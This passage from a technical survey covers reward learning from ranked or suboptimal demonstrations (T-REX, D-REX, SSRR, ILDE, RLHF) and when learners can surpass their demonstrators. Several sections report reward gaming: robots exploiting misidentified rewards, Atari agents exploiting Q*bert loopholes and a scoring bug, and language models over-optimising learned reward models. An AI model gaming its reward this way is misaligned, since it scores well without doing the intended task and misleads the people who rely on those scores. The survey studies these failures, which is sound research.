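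The loss is smallest when the middle run's score is halfway between the other two, at r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2. If the first run has no noise and the third is completely random, this is true whether the middle run has 50% noise or 1%.

The theorem assumes that training can set the three totals freely. In practice, a run with 1% noise passes through nearly the same states as a run with none, so a network that adds up rewards over states cannot easily give the two runs very different scores. The theorem shows a bias in the loss, but it does not predict the reward that D-REX will learn.

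To find out how performance really depends on noise, Chen and colleagues trained policies to convergence on five Atari games and five simulated robots, then added noise. The curves differed between tasks, but an S-shaped function fitted nearly all of them well:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

Here η is the noise level, c sets the height of the curve, k its steepness, and x₀ and y₀ its position. The average R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.996, compared with 0.812 for the relationship that Chen and colleagues attribute to D-REX. However, they measured these curves on well-trained policies, whereas the method has to work with a poor demonstrator's policy.

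Their method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), has three phases:

1. Run adversarial IRL (AIRL), a relative of GAIL, on the demonstrations to get a policy and a rough reward. Add different amounts of noise to the policy, record runs and score them with the rough reward.
2. Fit the S-shaped curve to these scores. The curve smooths out errors in the scores of individual runs.
3. Train a new reward network so that its total for each run matches the height of the curve at that run's noise level. Then train a policy on the new reward.

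Like D-REX, SSRR assumes that noise makes the policy worse, but it must also assume that the rough reward measures approximately how much worse. AIRL's reward is most reliable for behaviour close to the policy it is training, so Chen and colleagues developed Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise to that policy during training so that the reward is learned from more states.

They compared SSRR with D-REX on three robots, again using true returns:

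| Robot | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

Both methods beat the best demonstration on all three robots, SSRR by a much larger margin. But for each method, the researchers learned five rewards and trained a policy only on the one that correlated best with the true reward. A user who doesn't know the true reward can't make that choice, and so shouldn't expect the results in the table.

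The source of the noisy runs mattered at least as much as the S-shaped curve. SSRR and D-REX learned about equally accurate rewards from a cloned policy's runs. On the ant, the average correlation with the true reward was 0.65 for SSRR and 0.62 for D-REX, and on the hopper it was close to zero for both. With runs from Noisy-AIRL, the hopper correlations rose to 0.94 for SSRR and 0.88 for D-REX. The curve made a large difference only on the ant, where the Noisy-AIRL runs gave correlations of 0.97 for SSRR and 0.20 for D-REX.

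### A table-tennis robot

Chen and colleagues also tested SSRR on a real robot arm that had to return a table-tennis ball with topspin. They guided the arm by hand through five weak strokes that narrowly cleared the net and had little speed or spin. They could not use completely random joint movements on this robot, so they added between zero and eight smooth random disturbances to the joint speeds in each stroke. The strokes got clearly worse as the number of disturbances increased.

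The trained policy returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations on average, and 75% of its strokes succeeded, compared with 20% for AIRL. The speed comparison uses ten successful strokes and excludes misses. All five demonstrations cleared the net, so the robot returned the ball faster than its demonstrator but less reliably.

Chen and colleagues' abstract also reports 40% more topspin. They measured spin by the ball's downward acceleration, which rose by 14%. The spin itself may have increased by more than 14%, because gravity accounts for part of the acceleration in both cases.

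This is one of the few tests in which a learner outperformed a person on a physical task without anyone ranking the runs. But the test was small, and the demonstrator's strokes were weak.

### Other ways to make a policy worse

A year later, the same researchers described two weaknesses of noise in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021). A random action does little harm while a robot is idle and a lot of harm during a difficult manoeuvre, so the amount of noise is an unreliable guide to the damage. Noise alone may also never produce the worst behaviour. A half-cheetah that moves at random stays roughly where it is, which is better than running backwards.

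They also tried to produce worse policies by giving AIRL fewer demonstrations or smaller networks, or by penalising large network weights more heavily. On the half-cheetah, the weight penalty led to a policy that scored 8,022, compared with 1,246 for the best demonstration. On the ant, all three approaches led to policies that scored about 950, well below the best demonstration's 1,559.

The ant results contradict the method's assumption that a heavier penalty always gives a worse policy. Policies trained with penalties of 1 and 100 performed well, while the one trained with a penalty of 10 acted at random. Varying the number of demonstrations produced rewards whose correlation with the true reward averaged 0.94, but the policy trained on the best of these rewards still failed, for reasons Chen and colleagues could not explain.

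### Ranking runs by when they happened

If a demonstrator is practising, later runs should tend to be better than earlier ones. Brown and colleagues tested this in their original T-REX paper. They reused the robot demonstrations but ranked them by time instead of true return.

T-REX still beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. The exception was the second ant stage, where T-REX travelled 1.3 and the best demonstration 54.6. Ranking by time did better than the true ranking in four cases and worse in the other four. In the first half-cheetah stage, T-REX travelled 51.4 when ranking by time, compared with 46.9 with the true ranking and 12.5 for the best demonstration. In the third hopper stage, GAIL, which uses no ranking, travelled slightly further than T-REX, 12.6 against 11.2.

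This test still depended on the true reward. PPO had trained the demonstrator on that reward, so the order of the runs contained much of the same information as a ranking by score. The researchers had also used the true returns to decide which runs to include. A person who practises might get tired or settle into a bad habit instead of improving, and a ranking by time would then favour whatever had changed between the early and late runs.

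### Ranking the frames of a video

Robotics researchers have recently applied the same idea within a single run. In a video of a robot successfully putting a cup on a shelf, the task is usually closer to completion in later frames than in earlier ones. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes this as a common assumption. Ranking frames this way requires no comparison between runs, but someone still has to choose videos in which the task succeeds.

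*Large Reward Models* (2026) shows how easily this produces data. The method takes videos from 24 sources and labels 11 evenly spaced frames from each video, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A model then learns to use an image and a description of the task to predict how far the task has progressed.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, trained a model on pairs of frames from the same video. If a video has T frames, the label for frames u and v is

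d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

The label is negative when the second frame comes from earlier in the video. These reversed pairs train the model to score lost progress negatively, even though every video shows a success. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each step is the predicted distance from the current frame to the next. In the main experiments, the learner also received a signal whenever it completed the task.

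The theory behind this method assumes that the expert is optimal. Suppose that every step gives a reward of -1 until the task is complete. Under an optimal expert, the value of a state is minus the number of steps left, so ranking frames by time is the same as ranking them by value. For a slow or clumsy expert, the time left measures only how long that expert would take to finish.

A learner can still outperform a slow expert under such a reward. If the expert takes a detour, the frames along it count as progress, but a policy that skips the detour collects the same total reward in fewer steps, and discounting makes that reward worth more. However, the learner can only improve on the expert's speed. If the expert always spills some water while pouring, the last frames show a full glass beside a puddle, and the model learns to treat that scene as the completed task.

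Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated manipulation tasks, using 100 videos per task from a scripted expert. After 200,000 interactions per task, the trained policies succeeded almost every time in nine of the ten. They also did better in nine tasks than policies trained on the simulator's own detailed reward, which Liu and colleagues think gave too little guidance before the robot touched an object. These results show that time can supply a useful reward, but not that the learner outperformed its expert, because the expert's videos already showed the tasks being completed and the learner also had the success signal.

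Back-and-forth movements are a problem for this approach. In a single frame, a hand reaching for a drawer can look the same as a hand withdrawing after putting something inside. If one is four steps from the end and the other is one step away, a model given only that frame predicts 2.5 for both. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model several recent frames so it can distinguish the two.

### Progress or the passage of time

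Researchers often test progress models by checking whether the models' scores rise during a successful video. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that any score that increases with time passes this test, even if it only measures elapsed time. The test therefore cannot show whether a model would detect that a robot had stalled or undone its own work.

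Liang and colleagues built a harder test from 1,117 videos of real robots. It includes cases where a robot makes the right movement without the intended effect, puts an object in the wrong place, or makes progress and then loses it. They tested 27 reward models. The best ones gave final scores good enough to rank whole runs, for instance to select training data. However, their step-by-step scores tracked how much of the run had elapsed more closely than the actual state of the task, which is a serious weakness for reinforcement learning because it usually relies on those scores.

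Some recent methods try to separate progress from time. *WARP-RM* (2026) speeds up and slows down parts of successful videos so that a model learns the pace of the task. A score of 1 means the average pace of the demonstrations, 0 means no progress, and a negative score means the robot is undoing its work. *Event2Reward* (2026) adds information about whether progress rises, stays level or falls within a run, so the score can drop when a robot loses progress. These changes make the assumption more realistic, but the demonstrations still define what a completed task looks like.

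### Ranking the expert above the learner

A learner can also produce the lower-ranked runs itself, with the expert's behaviour always ranked above its own. Chen and colleagues (2021) explain that AIRL trains its reward to score the demonstrations above the learner's runs, then trains the learner to increase its score, which results in behaviour close to the demonstrations.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method from 2024, applies this rule to language models. The current model answers prompts that already have answers in the training data, usually written by people or by a stronger model. Training then makes the answers in the data more probable, and the model's own answers less probable, relative to the current model. The updated model writes new answers and the process repeats. Similar methods use examples of good answers to train models to reason. A critic picks which of two answers is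 the expert's and which is the model's, and the model receives a reward when the critic is wrong.

These methods can improve a model a great deal if it starts out worse than the expert. But they assume the expert's answer is always better, which becomes false once the model overtakes the expert. Suppose the expert answers 70% of questions correctly, the model answers 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. Only the model is right in 27% of pairs, and only the expert is right in 7%. When exactly one answer is correct, the ranking therefore favours the wrong one in about four cases out of five. Further training would push the model back towards the expert's level.

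SPIN stops changing the model only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the expert's. Let D be the amount by which a new version of the model scores the expert's answer above the current model's answer. SPIN minimises the average of ln(1 + exp(−D)). If both answers come from the same distribution, swapping them changes the sign of D but not how often each pair occurs, so D averages zero. Because the loss is convex, its average then can't be lower than ln 2, or about 0.69. Leaving the model unchanged makes D zero for every pair and gives exactly this value, so further training can't reduce the loss.

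The same limit applies to GAIL and to matching feature expectations. In their theoretical analysis in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) note that when a learner is trained only to match the expert as closely as possible, the optimal policy is the expert's own. In the delivery robot example, ranking the expert above policy A gives an observed improvement of (−2, −1), the same weights that made Abbeel and Ng's algorithm abandon A.

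D-REX avoids this problem because it compares only the clone with noisier versions of it, never the expert with the policy it is training. The comparisons therefore remain just as valid when the new policy outperforms the expert.

### Rewarding novelty

Zhao and colleagues take another way past the limit. Their method, Imitation Learning with Double Exploration (ILDE), keeps the goal of matching the expert but adds a reward for doing something new. It looks for the policy π that minimises

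max over r of [J(expert, r) − J(π, r)] − λ × novelty(π)

J is the expected return under a reward r, and λ sets the importance of novelty. ILDE measures novelty by training a model on the demonstrations to predict what happens next. The worse its prediction, the more novel the event. With this extra term, the expert's policy is generally no longer optimal. In practice, ILDE also gives a bonus for reaching states unlike those the learner has visited recently.

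This method assumes that new situations tend to be good ones, and it does not rank anything. The assumption often holds in Atari, where a player usually has to make progress to see something new.

Zhao and colleagues tested ILDE on six Atari games with very little data. Each demonstration was the first tenth of what an expert program did before losing a life. The table shows the average score for each combination of rewards, as a multiple of the expert's score.

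| Rewards used | Average score (expert = 1) | Games above the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |
| Imitation and bonus for unvisited states | 0.64 | 2 of 6 |
| Imitation and novelty | 3.50 | 4 of 6 |
| Novelty only | 4.87 | 5 of 6 |
| Novelty and bonus for unvisited states | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| All three (ILDE) | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |

Most of the improvement came from novelty. Without the imitation reward, the learner used the demonstrations only to define what counted as new, and it still scored 4.71 times as much as the expert. Every combination without novelty did worse than the expert on average. The results also varied widely. In StarGunner, ILDE averaged 25,361 against the expert's 22,495, but its standard deviation over ten training runs was 38,557.

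Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ILDE succeeds partly because the game rewards curiosity, and not only because it works out what the expert intended. They found smaller gains on simulated robots, where novelty is less closely tied to reward. Rewarding novelty could be dangerous in other tasks. A careful driver's demonstrations contain no collisions, so a model trained on them would probably predict a crash badly, and the learner would earn a novelty reward for causing one.

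## Rewards that fit the rankings and fail beyond them

A learned reward can rank unseen runs correctly and still produce bad behaviour when a policy is trained to maximise it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this reward misidentification in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Daniel Brown, a co-author, also worked on T-REX and D-REX.

Suppose the delivery robot sounds its horn whenever it meets someone, so busier runs contain more horn blasts. Three ranked runs deliver 2, 3 and 4 parcels, with 20, 30 and 40 blasts. A reward of 1 per parcel and a reward of 0.1 per blast give these runs identical scores, so the ranking fits both rewards equally well. But a robot optimising the horn reward can park, sound its horn 1,000 times and score 100 without delivering anything.

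The number of horn blasts correlated with quality in the demonstrations only because of how the operator drove. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that raises the learned reward, and it often finds behaviour where such correlations no longer hold. No ranked run shows a parked robot sounding its horn, so nothing in the data contradicts the high score the learned reward gives it.

### Three robots with the wrong reward

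Tien and colleagues tested three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and mixed in random actions at six levels, from none to all. They recorded 324 runs and labelled which run in each of the 52,326 possible pairs had the higher true return. The data therefore included both excellent and very poor runs, and the labels contained no mistakes. Unlike the learner in the T-REX experiments, this one could succeed without outperforming its best demonstrations.

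| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward earned by its own policy | Learned reward earned by the true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that in every task, reinforcement learning found behaviour that earned more learned reward than the successful policy did, so the failures came from the learned reward rather than the optimisation.

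In the feeding task, almost every recorded run brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth in either direction, but the learned reward rose as the spoon moved from front to back, even past the mouth. Both rewards therefore rise as the spoon approaches from the front, for example from 30 cm to 10 cm away. At 20 cm behind the mouth, the true reward is as low as at 20 cm in front, but the learned reward is higher than at the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

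The arm in the reaching task folded up and spun. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds on average, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning raised the speed so much that this small weight outweighed everything else in the reward. The network had correctly ranked runs with a folded arm below runs that reached the target, but few if any of those folded arms were spinning fast.

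Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate on the feeding task from 6% to 60%. On the reaching task, the success rate rose only from 4% to 10%, and the average true return fell from −13 to −43.

The half-cheetah was an exception. With 7,140 comparisons or more, the learned reward no longer scored the policy trained on it much higher than the better policy. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a number the network receives directly. T-REX's most convincing results came from the same robot, so they may be weak evidence about tasks with more complicated goals.

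### Distractors, wrong labels and hidden information

The true reward for reaching depends only on the distance to the target and the force used. The network also received the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. When Tien and colleagues removed these distractors, performance improved greatly, and each one they left in lowered it by roughly the same amount. Removing distractors did not help with feeding, because the true reward there does depend on the spoon's position, and the network had only learned that relationship incorrectly.

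*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents a small benchmark built around such correlations. In some of its tasks, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water is a good sign of success, but an agent rewarded for calm water can earn that reward by standing still without ever reaching the goal.

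Even when fewer than 3% of the pairs were labelled wrongly, the policies performed much worse in Tien and colleagues' tests, although accuracy on test pairs stayed high. One network with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse behaviour than one trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy. T-REX had still worked with about 15% wrong pairs on the hopper, so tolerance for wrong labels must depend heavily on the task.

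Missing information caused the worst failure. In one version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time with a fully informed reward, but only 4% of the time when information about the food was withheld. It still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information. The robot could therefore observe enough to do the task, but not enough to infer the goal from the rankings. People who rank real demonstrations will often judge them by things that no sensor records.

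The learned reward for scratching failed for another reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the itch, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The network had all the inputs it needed to work this out, but it failed to do so even when it was made larger and trained on more data, with perfect labels and no distractors. Performance rose steeply once Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. But someone has to program that input, which is a large part of the work of writing a reward by hand.

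### Pong, Hero and Q\*bert

Reward misidentification also helps to explain some of T-REX's stranger Atari results. In Pong, Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward had overfitted to the poor demonstrations and gave high values to long games without a clear winner. All 12 demonstrations were defeats, and a longer defeat is probably a closer one, so length is a reasonable sign of quality until the players are evenly matched. Beyond that point it misleads, because a player who wins easily also finishes quickly. T-REX's policy ended up near that point, losing by an average of two points.

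Brown and colleagues think T-REX scored zero in Hero because its reward extrapolated poorly and the game is complex. The screen with the lowest learned reward showed the player's character dying in the explosion of its own bomb, which is sensible to penalise. They could not interpret the screen with the highest reward, so the learned reward seems to track failure but not clearly success.

In Q\*bert, by contrast, T-REX's policy scored very high even though its reward tracked the true score poorly. The player hops around a pyramid while an enemy called Coily gives chase. The policy learned to make Coily jump off the edge, which earns points each time. Rewarding survival alone had also led to a very high score in this game. T-REX's reward was positive at every step too, so its policy may have learned to get rid of Coily because doing so prolonged the game.

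Programs trained on the actual score find similar tricks. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a network and moves it towards the versions that score best. One of their Q\*bert players stopped trying to finish the level. It jumped off the pyramid whenever Coily was beside it, and Coily followed. It lost a life each time, but the points for killing Coily earned a new one, and the cycle repeated. Another player triggered a bug that made the platforms blink and the score climb to nearly a million, although that player scored low in 22 of 30 test games.

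Whether exploiting such a loophole counts as outperforming the expert depends on what the true reward is. If it is the game score, as in these experiments, T-REX clearly outperformed its demonstrator. If people wanted a program that completes levels, the score was the wrong measure, and a learner that recovered it perfectly might have used the same trick. Either way, the result doesn't support T-REX's central claim, that it works out what the demonstrator was trying to do. Its wins in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders are better evidence. In those games, the learned reward also tracked the true score on runs that scored much higher than any demonstration.

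### Asking about what the policy does now

T-REX learns its reward once and never revises it. The main alternative is to keep collecting comparisons while the policy trains, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and reinforcement learning trains it on the current learned reward.
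2. A person watches pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A network refits the reward to all the judgements so far.

If the feeding robot moved its spoon behind the head, a judge would rank that clip below one of successful feeding, and the faulty reward would no longer fit the data. Optimizing the policy against the reward exposes the reward's errors, and each exposed error becomes a training example when the judge ranks the clip.

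Christiano and colleagues got poor results when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same volley went on endlessly. T-REX's reward for Pong had much the same flaw.

People can also use comparisons of current behaviour to teach things that nobody can demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues taught the simulated hopper to do backflips with 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. There was no demonstrator for the hopper to outperform, because the training only required a judge who could recognise a backflip.

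Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined this method with demonstrations by an expert game tester. The policy first imitated the tester and then trained on a reward learned from comparisons. In most experiments, including those in the table, a program made the comparisons using the true score. The last column shows results for the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

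| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 19,844 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 79 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 803 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 99,320 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 34,900 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 74,456 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
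| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 99,450 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 101,120 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues say that they surpassed the demonstrator in two games, Pong and Enduro. Breakout makes a third if the test is the average score against the best demonstration, which is how Brown and colleagues counted. (Brown and colleagues also give the number of comparisons as 3,400, but the table's scores come from runs with 6,800.)

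Even with the true reward, the algorithm beat the best demonstration in just four of the nine games, so the learned reward was not the only obstacle. Part of the reason may be a training term that ties the policy to the expert by keeping the value of the expert's actions above that of all others. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed this term, the policy improved in Enduro, where the tester had played poorly, but got worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a program rarely scores any points without an expert to follow.

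Ibarz and colleagues then tested what the fresh comparisons contributed. They took the final reward from a successful run, froze it and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, with its learned reward rising sharply while its true score collapsed. When the comparisons continued during training, they saw only temporary drops of this kind. They concluded that ongoing human feedback effectively prevents the problem in Atari games.

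Using human judges caused other problems. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors who compared clips cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The policy sometimes dropped the ball because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the policy became passive.

Fresh comparisons give a learner the chance to correct a misidentified reward, but Tien and colleagues are less confident that it will. In a preliminary test, they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the earlier runs, and continued training both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds of this, the reward still ranked test pairs almost perfectly and the policy still performed badly.

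When no new behaviour is available, choosing carefully which recorded runs to compare may help a little. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti pick the run whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward, then sort it into a complete ranking. On a grid with lava, this gave an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard training with the same number of comparisons. Their method had the highest average in five of six tasks, but they trained only five policies per task and describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

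### Over-optimised reward models in language models

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. They fit a reward model to comparisons of answers, usually with the same pairwise loss as T-REX, and then train the language model to score well on it. The answers improve at first, but with further training the learned reward keeps rising while their true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

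*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people. The gold model supplied the comparisons, a second reward model learned from them, and the gold model then judged the results. Later work writes the gold score as

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 20 and is back to its starting level at about 148.

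Given the formula, an obvious precaution is to penalise divergence. In the 2022 experiments, at a given divergence, a penalty raised the learned reward but did not measurably improve the gold score. For their robots, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the policy's behaviour from the ranked runs and subtracted a penalty based on its output. The policy learned to exploit the classifier as well, and performance got worse.

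Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, using GPT-4 to judge the results. The same formula fitted well. Smaller models, and models held closer to the starting model, relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

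Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a limit K on the divergence, the gain over the starting model grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

The tests used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that the largest possible gain grows very slowly with more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises that gain by only 41%. The formula also implies that the limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A lower limit wastes some of the data, and a higher one risks over-optimisation.

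The proof assumes that every answer's true reward is an independent random draw. Comparing two answers then gives no information about a third, so the learner cannot extrapolate. It can only pick the best answer it has information about, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The linear rewards discussed earlier are the other extreme, where a few comparisons can guarantee an improvement of any size. In the experiments, the candidate answers came from the starting model, and optimisation selected among them or made some more probable. The good fit therefore shows how much a learner gains by selecting, but not how much it could gain from answers unlike any the starting model gives.

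Aouad and colleagues describe limiting a policy's divergence from its starting point as the consensus method against over-optimisation. This constraint makes a policy safer for the same reason that matching the expert is safe, but it also leaves little room to improve.

### Testing a reward before training on it

The usual way to test a learned reward is to train a policy on it and see how well the policy performs. This takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward. Checking the reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons takes much less computation, but in Tien and colleagues' robot experiments, rewards with high accuracy could still produce poor policies.

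Their measurements with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that depends on which states it covers, also show why. On the states in the ranked feeding runs, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward (0.136) than one learned from perfect labels (0.165). The order reversed on the states that policies reached during reinforcement learning (0.164 for noisy labels and 0.130 for perfect ones), so testing only on the ranked runs would have favored the worse reward.

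EPIC needs the true reward, which a real user does not have. In 2026, Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, proposed a test that needs only comparisons, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). It works in four steps:

1. Estimate from the preferred runs how valuable each action is to the expert.
2. Clone the policy behind the rejected runs.
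3. Shift this policy step by step towards the actions that are valuable to the expert, saving a version at each stage. With exact estimates, each version is provably better than the one before.
4. Run every version, score the runs with the reward under test, and compute the rank correlation between these scores and the known order.

A PPAC of 1 means the reward puts all the versions in the right order, and −1 means it reverses them. Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on the half-cheetah and on a grid where an agent must fetch a key and open a door. They compared it with Trajectory Alignment Consistency (TAC), which checks only whether a reward agrees with the recorded comparisons.

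| Reward under test | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, grid | PPAC, half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward plus terms that cancel over a run | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward plus a small bonus for another goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| True reward plus a large bonus for another goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (grid) or random (half-cheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

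TAC gave the maximum score to rewards with a large irrelevant bonus, while PPAC separated them clearly. Wang and colleagues also tried making the intermediate policies by adding noise to a clone of the expert, as D-REX does. With this version, the true reward scored 0.83 on the grid and the reward with a small irrelevant bonus scored 0.91. They suspect that the noisiest policies all behaved almost at random, so more noise no longer meant worse performance.

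PPAC is of limited use for predicting whether a learner will outperform its expert. It assumes that the preferred runs come from an optimal expert, whom no policy could beat, and its policies range only from the rejected behaviour to the expert's. The feeding robot's reward would probably score well, since it ranks every approach from the front correctly and goes wrong only behind the head. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score validates a reward only within the range of the recorded runs. They also tested only rewards they had written themselves, not rewards a network had learned from comparisons.

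## What has been proved about outperforming the expert

MWAL has a guarantee of improvement, as does a learner with ranked runs and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Neither guarantee applies to T-REX or D-REX, which learn their rewards with neural networks. In their paper on automatically ranked demonstrations, Brown and colleagues acknowledged that this lack of theory made it hard to predict when such methods would beat the demonstrator. They proved that a learner is certain to do so under a particular condition.

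### A sufficient condition

Suppose the learned reward is R̂(s) = w·φ(s), where the absolute weights add up to at most 1, and the true reward is R*(s) = R̂(s) + e(s). Let e_max be the largest absolute error in any state, π* the optimal policy for the true reward and π̂ the learner's policy. The expert's shortfall is the expected return of π* minus the average return of the demonstrations. The learner outperforms the average demonstration if

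expert's shortfall > ‖µ(π*) − µ(π̂)‖∞ + 2e_max / (1 − γ)

The first term on the right is the feature gap, the largest difference between the two policies' expectations for any single feature.

The proof compares the expert's shortfall with the learner's, which is

w·(µ(π*) − µ(π̂)) + E_π*[Σγᵗe(sₜ)] − E_π̂[Σγᵗe(sₜ)]

The first term is at most the feature gap, because the absolute weights add up to at most 1. Each of the two expectations lies within e_max / (1 − γ) of zero, because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ). The learner's shortfall is therefore no larger than the right-hand side of the condition. If the expert's shortfall is larger than that, the learner is ahead. (The last line of the published proof has a minus sign where the theorem correctly has a plus.)

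With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100. An error of 0.01 per state then adds 2 to the right-hand side, and an error of 0.1 adds 20. Suppose the optimal policy earns 90 and the expert earns 75, a difference of 15. The guarantee can hold with the smaller error, but with the larger one it fails even if the feature gap is zero. The closer the expert is to optimal, the smaller the error must be for the guarantee to hold.

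The theorem holds even when the learner and the demonstrator have different actions available. Brown and colleagues point out that a learner with a better body or better controls might therefore find a more efficient policy than the demonstrator could.

### Applying the condition

A learner cannot check the condition because every term in it is unknown. The expert's shortfall and the feature gap both depend on the true reward and the optimal policy, and the error e_max depends on the true reward.

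Assuming a small feature gap also comes close to assuming that the learner outperforms the expert. If the gap is small and the features describe the reward well, the learner already behaves almost like the optimal policy, so we should expect it to beat a poor expert.

The gap can also be large when the learner has done very well. Suppose the delivery robot's true weights are (0.66, 0.34) and it has learned (0.67, 0.33). Policy C has the highest true return, 5.98, but the robot chooses B because its learned return is slightly higher. B's true return is 5.96, well above the expert's 4. But B and C differ by 2 in smoothness and the expert's shortfall is only 1.98, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that B outperforms the expert.

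The feature gap drops out if the learner's policy is optimal for its learned reward. Write J(π, R) for the expected return of π under R. The learner's shortfall is the sum of three differences:

[J(π*, R*) − J(π*, R̂)] + [J(π*, R̂) − J(π̂, R̂)] + [J(π̂, R̂) − J(π̂, R*)]

The middle difference is zero or negative, because no policy earns more than π̂ under the learned reward. The other two compare one policy's return under the two rewards, so each is at most e_max / (1 − γ). The learner therefore beats the expert if

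expert's shortfall > 2e_max / (1 − γ)

If training doesn't reach the best policy for the learned reward, the shortfall is added to the right-hand side. This version requires no features and no limit on the weights. In the robot example, the error in the learned weights changes B's return by 0.06 and C's by 0.03, so the robot's return is at most 0.09 below the optimum, while the expert's is 1.98 below it.

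The largest error is a crude measure. Adding 0.1 to the learned reward in every state does not change which policy is best in a task that never ends, but it can add 20 to the right-hand side. Brown and colleagues' proof contains a sharper version that replaces 2e_max with the difference between the highest and lowest values of e(s), which is zero when the error is the same in every state.

### Why a good fit to the rankings does not bound the error

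T-REX has no guarantee because a good fit to the rankings does not imply a small e_max. The rankings cover only the recorded runs, while e_max covers every state. Suppose a learned reward is correct everywhere except in one state that no ranked run visits, where it is 1 and the true reward is 0. The learned reward ranks every recorded run correctly, and adding more runs that avoid the state would not reveal the mistake. With γ = 0.99, the error term is 200, twice the largest possible return. If the robot can reach that state quickly and stay there, it will earn close to the maximum learned reward and almost no true reward.

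Errors in the learned reward can also cancel out within the recorded runs. In the earlier example, rewarding horn blasts gave every ranked run the same total as rewarding parcels.

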